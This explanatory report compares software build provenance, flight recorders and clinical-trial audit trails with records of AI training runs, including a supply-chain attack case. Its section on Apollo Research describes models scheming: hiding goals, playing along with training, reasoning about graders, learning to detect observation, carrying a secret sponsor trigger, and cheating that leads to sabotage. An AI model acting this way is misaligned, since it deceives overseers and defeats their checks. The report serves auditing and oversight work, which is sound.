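# What software provenance, flight recorders and clinical-trial audit trails can teach audits of AI training

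## The four kinds of record and the training run they are compared with

A training record is the stored evidence of how an organisation trained an AI model: the data and code it used, the settings it chose, the copies of the model it saved during training, and the events and decisions of the run. This report calls the organisation the trainer, and anyone who checks its claims, such as an auditor, regulator, accident investigator or customer, the verifier. A verifier wants to know how the trainer made the model and whether anyone outside the organisation can check the answer. Software developers, aviation authorities and drug regulators have faced much the same question about programs, crashed aircraft and medical data, and most of the records they designed for it have been in use for years.

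In a post on its security blog, Google matched the usual questions about a piece of software with their counterparts for a model: who published it, which source code (or training code) went into it, which dependencies (or datasets) it used, and whether someone could have swapped or altered it after publication or during the build (or training). The post also explained that the process matters because inspecting a finished model is not enough to tell whether someone planted bad behaviour in it, just as it is hard to find malware by working backwards from a compiled program.

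A finished model is a file of numbers, often billions of them, that doesn't list the texts used to train it. Testers can question the model, but *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a developer can hide a model's capabilities from such tests. Knowing the training data would help an auditor choose better tests. If the data included texts on writing cyber-exploits, for example, the auditor could test for that ability. But if the auditor has only the developer's word for what the data were, that account may be false.

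### What happens in a training run

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. A language model computes with them to turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Before training they hold random values. The training program takes a batch, which is a small group of examples, measures how far the model's predictions miss, and works out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. The result is the gradient, and the program uses it to adjust all the weights at once. One such update from one batch is a training step. In its simplest version the step is

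$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights before step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient on that step's batch, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that the trainer sets. A large run repeats this a great many times. Most trainers use a more elaborate update rule, or optimizer, which also keeps running averages of earlier gradients. Those averages are the optimizer's state. The next step depends on them as well as on the weights, so someone who restarts a run from the weights alone will not get quite the same continuation.

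Several parts of training are random, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. The program draws its random numbers from a generator that starts from a single number, the random seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. The program also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and often of the optimizer's state, so that the trainer does not lose the whole run if hardware fails.

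Training usually goes through stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large, mixed collection. In fine-tuning, the trainer continues on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring program or a second model rewards the attempts, and the trainer's software updates the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. A recorded attempt is called a rollout. The model generates rollouts as it learns, so a record that lists only the input files leaves them out.

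Choi and colleagues propose that trainers give the verifier a "training transcript" containing the training data, the code and settings needed to repeat the process, and the series of checkpoints. The order of the data matters because the same examples in a different order lead to different weights. Much of this material already exists, since trainers routinely save checkpoints during large runs. But a transcript is easy to fake if nothing constrains it. A trainer could present the finished weights as the starting weights and claim that training began there. The finished weights are consistent with both that false history and the true one, so a verifier needs evidence from the run itself. But according to *SciCheck* (2026), a proposal for checking training runs in science, most integrity tools for machine learning validate the data and not the training process, and none of them produces a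 record that outsiders can audit independently.

### Hashes and signatures

Nearly every scheme for protecting such evidence uses hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. A trainer can therefore publish the hash of a dataset today, keep the dataset private, and reveal it next year to a verifier, who recomputes the hash to check whether the data are the same. A hash published for this purpose is called a commitment. A digital signature is made with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those data.

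Neither hashing nor signing makes a statement true. *Tribuo* (2021) describes a machine-learning library for Java that stores SHA-256 hashes of the training data with each model. Someone who has the data file can check it against the hash, but the hash is no use without the file. If a trainer hashes and signs an incomplete list of datasets, the signature is valid but the list is still incomplete. Google makes a similar point about signing models: users can confirm from the signature that they have the model the trainer uploaded, but not how the trainer made it.

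### Where the four older records came from

Provenance is information about where an artifact came from and which process and inputs produced it. For models, *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) describes it as the history of how people built, trained and modified the model, including its architecture, parameters, datasets and computing environment. For ordinary software, the demand for build provenance grew out of attacks that happened after the source code was written and before the software reached users. Reviewing the source code would not have caught the SolarWinds or Codecov attacks. At SolarWinds, attackers compromised the system that compiled the company's software and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build. At Codecov, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place from which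 users downloaded the product.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that counters these attacks with an attestation, a signed statement from the build platform that identifies the platform, the source and the other inputs. The levels grade how hard the statement is to forge. SLSA's documentation compares a list of software components to an ingredient label on food, and SLSA to the hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals that make the label believable. Google argues that the scheme fits AI with little change, since training is a "build" that turns input data into output data and a dataset is a dependency, though it concedes that describing datasets and pre-trained models needs more work. The scheme fits less well when the producer's honesty is in doubt, as it often is with a closed model. SLSA protects an honest producer and its customers against tampering,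 but its documentation states that it has no solution for a malicious producer of closed-source software.

Reproducible builds remove some of the need to trust the producer. The Reproducible Builds project, which popularised the idea, calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the result. A rebuild therefore tests whether a program really follows from the source named in its provenance. According to the project's *History*, engineers built the GNU tools reproducibly in the early 1990s, but most people then forgot about it. Proposals on the mailing list of Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, met little enthusiasm in 2000 and 2007.

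Bitcoin and the surveillance disclosures of 2013 changed that. Bitcoin users needed assurance that the program they downloaded would not steal their money, and from 2011 a tool named Gitian let independent people build the same Bitcoin software and compare the results. After the 2013 disclosures, Mike Perry, who worked on the Tor Browser, feared malware that would infect the build process and reach millions of machines in one officially signed update. A signature would not protect users, because the publisher would unknowingly sign the infected version, but a stranger who rebuilt the program would get a different file. In August 2013 the Debian developer Lunar made the case for reproducible builds at the project's annual conference, in *Byte-for-byte identical reproducible builds?* (2013). In the first large test, that September, 24% of 5,240 Debian packages were reproducible. By early 2015,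 83% of the main collection was. Many of the obstacles were trivial in themselves, such as a timestamp or folder name in the output.

Flight recorders show investigators what happened before an accident, since the people who knew are often dead. The first attempts to require them failed for lack of a device. According to *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006), a history from the US accident-investigation board, the Civil Aeronautics Board drafted a rule after a series of crashes in the early 1940s, postponed it three times and withdrew it in 1944. It issued another in 1947 and withdrew that a year later. A lasting rule came in 1957 and gave airlines until July 1958 to fit crash-protected recorders to airliners that weighed over 12,500 pounds and flew above 25,000 feet. The recorders had to log altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration against time. Early recorders scratched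 these traces on metal foil that moved at about six inches an hour. A whole accident might occupy a tenth of an inch, so investigators read the traces through a microscope.

David Warren, a fuel chemist in Melbourne, had the idea of recording voices as well. Seven of the new Comet jet airliners crashed between 1952 and 1954, killing 110 people, and Warren attended a meeting of experts who had almost no evidence to work from. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Black box invented*, he remembered a pocket dictation machine from a trade fair and proposed putting something like it in the cockpit. (The museum dates the idea to 1954, but the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Black box flight recorder* dates it to 1953.) His prototype used steel wire to record four hours of cockpit sound and eight instrument readings, taken four times a second. Pilots opposed it because they thought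 employers might use it to spy on them, according to Imperial College London's *Obituary* of Warren. In 1967 Australia nonetheless became the first country to require both a data recorder and a voice recorder in major aircraft.

A clinical trial's audit trail is a time-stamped log that the computer writes automatically whenever someone creates, changes or deletes an entry. It shows whether anyone has altered the data. Its best-known American legal basis is the US Food and Drug Administration's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), which covers everything the agency oversees. Work on the regulation began after drug manufacturers approached the agency in 1991 about replacing paper records under the manufacturing rules. Its preamble explains how paper protected against hidden changes. Someone who corrects a paper form crosses out the old value and leaves it legible, and a forger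 usually leaves traces. In a database, a user can overwrite a value and destroy the original without leaving any sign of the change.

eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* reproduces the regulation's current text, which requires a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped trail in which changes must not obscure earlier entries. Suppose a clinic enters a patient's blood pressure as 150 and a week later someone changes it to 130. The trail keeps both values, with the times and the user's identity, so an inspector can ask why the value was changed. *The Audit Trail Advantage* (Brandt, 2014) quotes FDA guidance for study sites, which adds that agency staff should be able to read the trail on the spot. The trail doesn't show whether the original measurement of 150 was correct.

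### Checking beforehand, investigating afterwards, deterring

Provenance and reproducible builds are mostly used to check software before anyone relies on it. SLSA, for example, describes a download program that refuses any package unless a trusted builder made it. For that kind of check, the record has to arrive with the software in a machine-readable form, and somebody has to have decided in advance what counts as a failure. Investigators, by contrast, open a flight recorder after a crash, and its designers could not have known which reading would matter. Recording many kinds of data and surviving the crash are therefore more important for a flight recorder than being quick to check.

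The audit trail can also serve an investigation, but much of its value comes from people knowing that it is running. The FDA rule also requires written policies that hold individuals accountable for what they sign electronically, expressly to deter falsification. This was a real concern, since one commenter on the draft rule argued that supervisors should be free to replace their subordinates' signatures on signed records with their own, which the agency called falsification. Choi and colleagues make a similar assumption in their scheme for AI, where the dishonest trainer is a "covert adversary", a cryptographers' term for someone who will cheat only if discovery is unlikely. The verifier then need not examine everything, provided that the trainer cannot tell what will go unexamined and has something to lose.

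Governments and customers would want training records for all of these purposes, and a record that suits one may be useless for another. If a trainer deletes its datasets and keeps only their hashes, a verifier with a copy from elsewhere could still use the hashes to check whether the copy matches the original data. But an investigator who wants to know what the model learned from the data, perhaps two years later and after someone has been hurt, would have no data to examine.

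### Black boxes for robots and deployed systems

The flight recorder has already served as a model for AI, though for recording machines in operation rather than their training. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry an equivalent device that continuously records sensor readings and internal status. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) modelled the device closely on transport recorders. It has limited storage and overwrites the oldest entries, as an aircraft's data recorder does after 17 to 25 hours and a car's after as little as 30 seconds.

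*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) later set out a draft standard for time-stamped records of the robot's sensor readings, the commands sent to its motors, what the motors did, and the software's decisions, with reasons where possible. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so recording cannot disturb the robot. Each entry carries a checksum from a non-cryptographic hash, which is good at catching accidental corruption but offers little protection against deliberate forgery. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) tested the approach on a staged accident in which volunteers played the wearer of a powered exoskeleton, the witnesses and the investigators. The investigators used the recorded data alongside the testimony to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent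 it from happening again.

Such a box can show that a robot misread a sensor at 14:03. If the robot's software misreads that kind of scene because of the examples its makers trained it on, the cause lies months earlier and in another organisation's files. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) proposes joining the two kinds of record in one tamper-evident ledger. It would run from the collection of pre-training data through fine-tuning to deployment and monitoring, and include the approvals and waivers that people gave along the way. In one of the paper's invented cases, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers need the deployment record to find out which version of the model was live that day and with which prompts. The bank had also fine-tuned the model on old customer-service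 transcripts, after a risk committee approved them. If the bad advice came from the transcripts, the evidence is in the training record.

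## What goes into the record

The bank's training record contains only what somebody chose to store, usually before anyone knew what would go wrong. Software developers, aviation authorities and drug regulators each wrote down that choice as a list of what a record must contain.

### What a build statement contains

A SLSA provenance statement starts with its subject, the file or files that the build produced. It names the builder, the platform that ran the build, which readers have to trust to fill in the statement correctly. The build type identifies the template the platform followed. External parameters are the settings a user of the platform chose, and internal parameters are those the platform set for itself. Dependencies are the files the build needed, with their hashes. If a developer asks for a build of a project's "main" branch, which changes whenever someone adds code, the statement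 records "main" as an external parameter and the exact version fetched, with its hash, as a dependency. Similarly, if the settings file for an AI training run lists "filtered web text, latest version", the record also needs the hash of the exact version used.

SLSA requires some parts of the record to be more complete than others. At level 3, the highest build level so far, the external parameters must be complete, so that outsiders have no other way to influence the build. The platform need only make its best effort to list all the dependencies, in any order. Start and finish times are optional. The statement can also list by-products such as logs, but the specification recommends including only files that are likely to be useful later and hard to reproduce, not every intermediate file.

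Known attacks explain much of this selection. For example, SLSA's documentation cites The Great Suspender, a browser extension for which an attacker published software that wasn't built from the claimed source code. A statement naming the real sources would have let users notice. The order in which the platform fetched the files was irrelevant to the attack. In training, however, order matters, and the intermediate files include the checkpoints, so a trainer who copied SLSA's list unchanged would leave out two of the things a verifier most needs.

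A bill of materials is a simpler document that lists components without describing the process that combined them. The two main formats for software, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have versions for AI. Koch (2026) writes in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* that these versions extend the inventory to models, datasets, frameworks, configurations and provenance. Koch also describes a tool that generates such lists for running systems, including training jobs, and marks each attribute as declared, inferred or unresolved. Those marks would be useful in a training record because they separate what the trainer asserted from what a program observed. But Koch warns that a list of components doesn't show that the assembled system meets any requirement. The list would show the bank's reviewers that the old transcripts went into the model, but not how often the training program used them or at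 what stage.

### How the list of flight data grew

The American rule, eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* (August 2026 text), lists 91 kinds of flight data, or parameters, including time, altitude, airspeed, brake pedals, de-icing and computer failure. Jet and turboprop airliners built after 19 August 2002 must record the first 88. The last three concern the rudder system and apply only to Boeing 737s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added these in *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations for Boeing 737 Airplanes* (2008).

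The rules also specify range, accuracy and sampling interval for each parameter. The time count advances every four seconds, and all the data must line up in time to within one second, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix M to Part 121* (2012). The 2008 edition of Appendix M gives a sampling interval of one second for pressure altitude. Airlines must also keep the documents that convert the recorded values into physical units. A training record needs an equivalent because trainers usually store text as numbers, and nobody can read it without the table that maps each number to a fragment of text.

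Regulators left the short list of 1957 almost unchanged until 1972, and then expanded it only for aircraft types certified after September 1969. As Grossi explains, this let manufacturers keep building older types, such as the 737, under the 1957 rules. Accident investigators kept asking for more data, and the FAA repeatedly refused, mainly citing cost. After several prominent accidents in the early 1980s, the FAA issued rules in 1987 and 1988 that added parameters for older types and required 28 on airliners built after 11 October 1991.

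Two crashes showed that flight recorders still left out data investigators needed. In March 1991 a United Airlines 737 rolled to the right near Colorado Springs and dived into the ground, killing all 25 people aboard. In September 1994 a USAir 737 crashed in much the same way near Pittsburgh, killing 132. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), a letter from the US accident-investigation board to aircraft manufacturers, explains that the first aircraft recorded five parameters and the second eleven. Neither recorded the position of the rudder or the pilots' pedals, so investigators could not establish whether the rudder had moved or who or what had moved it. They then examined twelve other 737 incidents involving odd rudder movements or rolls the pilots had not commanded, and had little evidence except the crews' memories.

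The board explained the gap by noting that the required data reflected its experience of past accidents and the capacity of the recorders. For decades, many of the accidents it investigated had involved wind shear, runway overruns or aircraft flown into the ground under control, so the list covered the aircraft's performance and neglected the controls. Even the newer rules let airlines record either the pilot's input or the movement of the control surface if one could be worked out from the other. The 737 investigations showed that in some failures the surface could move independently of the pilot's controls, so investigators would be unable to infer one from the other in the cases where they needed to.

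Recording more data made a large difference. The recorder on an ATR-72 that crashed in Indiana in October 1994 had captured 98 parameters. Within hours of receiving it, investigators knew that the autopilot had disengaged as the wing's angle to the airflow reached five degrees, and that the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, had swung almost fully to one side within a quarter of a second. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations within days, before it had determined the probable cause.

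The FAA adopted the list of 88 parameters in 1997. During the consultation, the manufacturer AVRO objected that the list seemed designed around one type of aeroplane with a small number of accidents. The FAA conceded in *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) that it could look that way, but replied that the parameters concerned functions common to all aeroplanes. Another manufacturer, Embraer, wanted to keep deriving control movements from other data. The FAA refused because derived values could depend on too many variables to support a finding of probable cause.

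Some aircraft now record far more than the law requires. Airbus' *What is a black box and how does it work* (2024) reports that the A350's recorders capture around 3,500 parameters, compared with around 100 for the early A300B2. This is partly because modern aircraft already send many sensor readings over a shared digital channel, so recording another one often needs little new wiring. Training programs similarly already compute the error, the gradient and the reward, so the extra work is in storing them.

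### What clinical-trial rules ask for

The American rule on audit trails, 21 CFR 11.10(e), requires the time-stamped log of entries and changes described earlier. The log must remain available to the agency for as long as the record itself has to be kept. The rule doesn't list medical measurements or mention the reason for a change.

Inspectors expect an entry to be attributable to the person who made it, legible, contemporaneous with the event, original (the first recording or a true copy) and accurate, which they abbreviate as ALCOA. Under ICH E6(R3), the international guideline for good clinical practice whose main text was adopted in January 2025, source records should have these qualities and be complete. Computer systems should also preserve the original entry and any later changes, with the reasons for the changes where appropriate.

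Each trial's protocol, the plan written before the trial starts, specifies which measurements to take. ALCOA sets quality standards for any entry, so it transfers to training more easily than a list of parameters does. A settings file that an engineer reconstructs after the model's release is not contemporaneous. A graph of average reward is not the original record if the trainer has thrown away the rollouts behind it. And if the log shows that "the system" lowered the learning rate, a verifier can't tell whether an automatic schedule or an engineer made the change.

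### Whether training has a list of known failures

All three fields started from failures they already knew: substituted source code, particular kinds of crash, and overwritten data. A similar list exists for deliberate attacks on AI training. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that develops signed labels for photographs and video, describes the main ones in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. It says an attacker can add or alter training data, change the training software, or modify the finished weights. An attacker can also poison a model by tampering with how the data are divided or the order in which the model sees them.

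Trainers know many ordinary engineering failures too. Hardware breaks, the error suddenly shoots up, or a badly written scoring program rewards cheating. But there are hardly any investigated cases of the harms that worry safety researchers most, so there is little to base a list of what to record on. A trainer who recorded only what mattered in earlier failures would repeat the mistake of the 737 rules. Since "record everything" is not a specification either, a better starting point is SLSA's test for by-products, which is to keep what may be useful later and cannot easily be made again.

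The test gives different results for different kinds of training material. A trainer can usually reconstruct the sequence of batches from the data, the code and the random seeds, if all three survive. Reproducing a rollout requires the state of the model at the time of the attempt, the exact task and the random draws. Nobody can regenerate an engineer's reason for changing a dataset. The following list combines the older practices with what Choi and colleagues, C2PA and others propose for AI.

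| Field | What the trainer would store | What a verifier could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Data and their order | Each dataset, its hash, the filters applied and the sequence of batches | Whether and when the model saw a given text |
| Code | Exact versions of the training program and its libraries, with the step at which each came into use | Whether a fault or a hidden change affected the updates |
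| Settings | Learning rate, batch size, optimizer and every later change | Why the run behaved differently after a certain step |
| Seeds | Random seeds, and the generator's state at each restart | Which random choices the program made |
| Hardware | Type and number of chips, division of work among them, faults | Whether equipment could explain an irregularity |
| Checkpoints | Weights and optimizer state, each linked to its predecessor | When a behaviour appeared or disappeared |
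| Rollouts | Complete attempts with their rewards and training steps | What the trainer's system rewarded in practice |
| Reward models and tasks | Each version of the scoring program or model, and the tasks it scored | Whether a faulty scorer rewarded cheating |
| Evaluations | Test, checkpoint tested and full results, including unwelcome ones | What the trainer knew, and when |
| Restarts | Time, cause, checkpoint used, batches skipped or repeated | Which steps led to the final weights |
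| Branches | Every continuation from a shared checkpoint, including abandoned ones | What else the trainer tried |
| Human decisions | Who decided, what they had observed, what they changed and why | Whether a change repaired a cause or covered a symptom |

### Why a large run is not one build

The last three rows have almost no counterpart in a SLSA statement, which describes one execution with one set of inputs. Meta's OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights that was trained on 992 graphics processors and released in 2022, shows why those rows are needed. Meta also published its engineers' logbook of what went wrong and what they did about it, which few developers of large models have done.

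In the accompanying paper, *OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models* (2022), Meta reported that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines over two months. It estimated that there were also over 70 automatic restarts. Sometimes the error began to grow instead of shrinking, so the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. They also switched to a simpler optimizer mid-run, found that progress soon stalled, and switched back. They moved to a newer version of one of the underlying software libraries during the run as well.

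No single settings file describes a training run in which engineers intervened. A verifier with the original code, settings and all the data still could not derive the final weights, because the interventions were also inputs. Each stretch between interventions is closer to what SLSA means by a build. C2PA recommends a similar approach, in which every checkpoint is a separate artifact that lists the previous checkpoint and the training dataset as its ingredients. A fine-tuned model likewise lists the base model and the new data.

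A chain of this kind leads back from the released model through its ancestors, so it omits the branches that the trainer abandoned. Those branches may still have shaped the result, because the engineers learned from them what to do next. C2PA's guidance also allows provenance for the final model alone if there are no intermediate checkpoints or the developer will not use them for a release. That is reasonable for tracing which public model descends from which, but the unreleased checkpoints may be the most informative part of the record for an investigator.

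### Apollo's argument for recording the middle of training

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued in a July 2026 post that outside experts should carry out training-run assessments, which closely examine the stages after pre-training. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides those goals or its abilities from them.

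According to Apollo, a scheming model can escape detection in tests of the final checkpoint only if it meets two conditions. It must be competent enough to avoid visible misbehaviour while the developer is watching effectively, and its reasoning must be too obscure for anyone to predict what it would do in other circumstances. Assessing the training run therefore adds something only if scheming is easier to detect during training than afterwards.

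Apollo thinks signs of scheming would appear at some point. In the route it considers most plausible, a model undergoing reinforcement learning on long tasks acquires a goal of its own and learns that it earns more reward by playing along with the training. This is difficult at first, so the model works it out in its chain of thought, the text it writes before answering. Apollo cites as evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged models that reason about their graders during training, apparently more as training continues. In a second route, training draws out a generally ill-intentioned character that the model picked up from its pre-training texts. Apollo expects such a character to misbehave in obvious ways before it learns what its overseers notice, and cites an experiment in which models that learned to cheat on their tasks also attempted sabotage. Apollo considers scheming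 that arises in pre-training unlikely, and doubts that anyone could detect it during training with present methods.

The other half of the argument is that the signs then fade. Training penalises visible misbehaviour, so the model learns to pay closer attention to whether it is being watched. Many trainers also penalise long chains of thought, so reasoning that has become routine drops out of the text. Training the model to sound polite and harmless may soften the wording of what remains. A developer who finds alarming passages may also train on more pleasant examples until such passages stop appearing.

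Apollo's evidence that reasoning drops out of the text is thin. On the same set of tests, GPT-5.6 was less likely than GPT-5.5 to mention that it was being tested, and Apollo suggests that recognising a test has become too easy to need spelling out. But these are two different models, not two checkpoints from one run, and the newer one may simply think about tests less. The post calls its author "very uncertain" whether scheming is substantially easier to detect during training. It puts the chance that its claims about behaviour and chains of thought are both true somewhere above 50%, with less confidence in the one about chains of thought. It argues that even a plausible case would justify starting the practice.

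A model's training history matters when a property is hard to verify in the finished model and easier to verify during training. For properties that testers can readily check at the end, Apollo accepts the objection that the history is irrelevant because only the released model can do harm. If an early checkpoint used slurs and the final one doesn't, the early one no longer matters. Apollo's clearest example of a case where history does matter, which doesn't depend on its theory of scheming, is a model trained to secretly serve a particular sponsor whenever a certain phrase appears. Testers would have to guess the phrase, but an inspector could find it in the training data if the record includes all of that data.

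Apollo acknowledges that no one has yet seen a scheming model in the wild, so even an assessor with perfect access would not know exactly what to look for. Scheming might also leave no detectable signs at any stage, or better methods for reading a model's internal computations might make these assessments unnecessary. Apollo also plans to carry out the assessments itself, so it has an interest in the demand for them.

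### Checkpoints, data and decisions as evidence

Apollo divides the evidence into three kinds, which an outside assessor could gain access to in stages. One kind is checkpoint evaluations, in which the assessor tests models saved partway through the run for behaviour such as playing along with training or seeking power. These tests can show that a tendency rose and then vanished, but not whether the model behaved that way on its actual training tasks, where rewards would have strengthened the behaviour.

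The assessor needs to inspect the fine-tuning examples, the reinforcement-learning tasks and reward models, and the rollouts with their details. These data inspections may show where a behaviour came from. Apollo has the impression from talking to developers' employees that they trace nearly every failure to a local cause, such as bad fine-tuning data or a broken reward model. If they are right, the cause is fairly easy to find and remove. Weak pressure spread over hundreds of tasks would be much harder to find and correct, and Apollo suspects that busy teams have an incentive to settle for the local explanation.

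Process reviews examine what the developer noticed during the run and how it responded. If a model starts to exploit a flaw in its scoring program, for example, the developer can fix the program and resume from a checkpoint saved before the exploit began, or it can keep training the same model and add examples meant to overwrite the cheating. Either response may be sensible on its own. But a developer that keeps adjusting the training until the warning signs disappear may end up selecting a model that shows no warning signs, whether or not the problem is fixed. An assessor who had every dataset but no account of these decisions could miss that this had happened.

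Clinical trials have a longer-established way of handling changes of plan. The protocol fixes in advance what the researchers will do and measure. To change it substantially, the sponsor writes an amendment, which an ethics committee normally has to approve before it takes effect. If a change is needed to protect participants from an immediate hazard, the researchers may make it at once and report it afterwards. A logged reason does a similar job for changes to single data entries.

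Apollo's process log resembles the logged reason more than the amendment, because the reviewer reads about the developer's actions only afterward. Requiring prior approval would have been unworkable for many of the OPT-175B restarts, since hundreds of processors would have sat idle. A developer could still write a plan before the run, state which kinds of repair it expects to make, and log departures from it. Reviewers could then compare the developer's decisions with the plan, but they would still need a standard for judging those decisions. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this repeated correction is acceptable.

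## Who controls the recorder

Apollo's reviewers would be reading a log that the developer had kept. Nearly every other part of a training record has the same weakness, because the developer's staff and software write the entries on machines the developer controls. Signing the entries doesn't help if the developer also holds the key. A verifier therefore has to ask who could have written, altered or stopped the record, and whether any of them would gain from a false one.

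### Whom one has to trust at each SLSA level

Software developers have answered this question most explicitly. Many now build releases on a hosted service instead of their own computers. This service, called a build platform, fetches the source code, runs the developer's build steps and produces the finished package. SLSA's build levels differ mainly in who could forge the provenance statement that comes with the package.

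Level 1 only requires the platform to produce a statement automatically. The statement may be incomplete and unsigned, and SLSA's specification calls this level "trivial to bypass or forge". Level 1 is useful for catching honest mistakes, such as a release built from code that never reached the official repository. Anyone who relies on the statement must trust everyone who could have altered it.

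At level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs the statement, so nobody can change it afterwards without invalidating the signature. But the developer still controls the environment in which the build steps run, and the platform doesn't have to keep its signing credentials out of reach of those steps. Users therefore have to trust every developer who can influence the build. According to the specification, forgery may still be easy, and level 2 should mainly deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired.

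Level 3 adds two requirements. The platform must prevent one build from influencing another, even within the same project, and it must keep the signing secrets away from any step that the developer defines. Users then have to trust the platform's operator instead of each developer. But on GitHub, a code-hosting site, developers currently reach level 3 by calling a shared build procedure. The SLSA project says that "the trust root moves rather than disappears", because users have to trust whoever controls that procedure.

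Someone first has to examine the platform's design to determine the highest level at which its statements can be trusted, because a statement cannot establish its own level. Others then accept statements signed with that platform's key up to that level.

An SLSA statement covers one build, while in-toto, a related framework whose format SLSA recommends for its statements, covers a sequence of steps. The project's owner specifies in advance who may carry out each step and in what order. Each party signs a claim about its own step, and a customer can check that the expected parties did the work in the expected order. In training, one team might sign for the filtered data, another for pre-training and a third for fine-tuning. If someone swapped the dataset between the first team and the second, the hash of what the first delivered would not match the hash of what the second received. But separate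 signatures don't protect against signers who all lie together, and a company that employs all three teams and keeps all three keys can produce a consistent set of signatures for a false history.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack publishes open-source components for building websites. Developers download them from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. One component has over 12.7 million downloads a week, according to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026). Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. The malware searched for passwords and keys on the computers of people who installed it, then used what it found to infect packages from other publishers. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

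InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) explains that the attackers abused permissions TanStack's release process already had, rather than stealing its npm credentials. The build platform did not isolate builds from one another, so an outsider's code could influence a later, legitimate release build. It also did not protect the signing identity from code running inside that build. The malicious packages therefore carried valid attestations that correctly named the platform, repository and release procedure.

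Two security companies took this as a failure at SLSA's highest level. Kurmi (2026), writing for StepSecurity, reported that the packages carried valid level 3 attestations and called this the first documented case for an npm worm (malware that spreads by itself). Snyk also put the attestations at level 3 and concluded that provenance is necessary but not sufficient. Provenance shows which repository's build process produced a package, but not whether anyone authorised that run or whether the code was safe.

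The SLSA project replied that npm's built-in provenance meets only level 2. Level 3 requires a platform to stop a build from reaching the platform's secrets, altering the next build's environment, or planting false material in storage that another build uses. The attack did all three, so a platform that enforced these rules would have blocked this route.

The SLSA project is right about the levels. It was defending its own specification, but anyone can check its argument against the published requirements. The security companies are right about the practical effect, because a user who checked only that the attestation was valid would have accepted the malware. Two companies that specialise in this work mistook the platform for level 3, so ordinary customers can hardly be expected to recognise its actual level.

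According to Snyk, the malicious versions came from TanStack's official release procedure on its main branch. Snyk advises publishers to authorise releases only from a named procedure on a named branch, which is sensible but probably would not have blocked these versions. The SLSA project also acknowledges that a check for the expected builder would have passed.

The failed builds were a more useful clue. The malware broke TanStack's tests, so both release runs failed, yet new packages appeared on npm during them. An alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes, according to the SLSA project, but the standard tools for checking provenance don't check whether a run succeeded. An independent rebuild from the clean source would also have produced a different file from the published one. Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes,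 and TanStack learned of it from them. InfoQ reports that TanStack later acknowledged the attack could have gone unnoticed far longer if the tests had not broken.

The SLSA project says that even level 3 has a limit. A platform can accurately record what ran inside its boundary, but its record doesn't establish whether the producer meant to run it. Users can rely on level 3 for assurance that the platform faithfully turned the source into a package. If someone has already slipped malicious code into the source, the package will be malicious even though the attestation is accurate.

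### Recorders that the recorded party can stop

TanStack's attestations were true but misleading. An aircraft's recorder can fail more simply, by stopping, because it draws its power from the aircraft and someone on board may be able to cut that power. On 19 December 1997, SilkAir flight 185, a Boeing 737 flying from Jakarta to Singapore, dived from cruising height into a river in Sumatra, killing all 104 people aboard. Both recorders had stopped before the dive began, the voice recorder first and the data recorder about six minutes later.

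The Indonesian investigators found no technical evidence that explained the crash and did not determine its cause. The NTSB disagreed and thought deliberate action by a pilot explained the evidence best. In 2004 a Los Angeles jury instead blamed a defect in the rudder's control mechanism and held the manufacturer liable. The gap in the recordings did not settle the dispute, because an equipment fault, a power loss and a deliberate disconnection can all look the same in the record.

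European rules for clinical trials try to ensure that such gaps are documented. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023) says that ordinary users should not be able to switch off an audit trail, and that if an administrator does so, the system should automatically log it. Users should also be unable to change the clock that supplies the time stamps. A training recorder could follow the same rules with little effort, though someone who controls the whole machine could also delete the log entry showing that the recorder was off.

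Under the guideline, a trial's sponsor should also never have exclusive control of the data entered in a computerised system. The sponsor is the company or institution responsible for the trial, and often hopes to sell the drug. The investigator, the doctor responsible for the trial at a clinic, keeps an independent copy that the sponsor has never held, and others must be able to check everything the sponsor holds against it.

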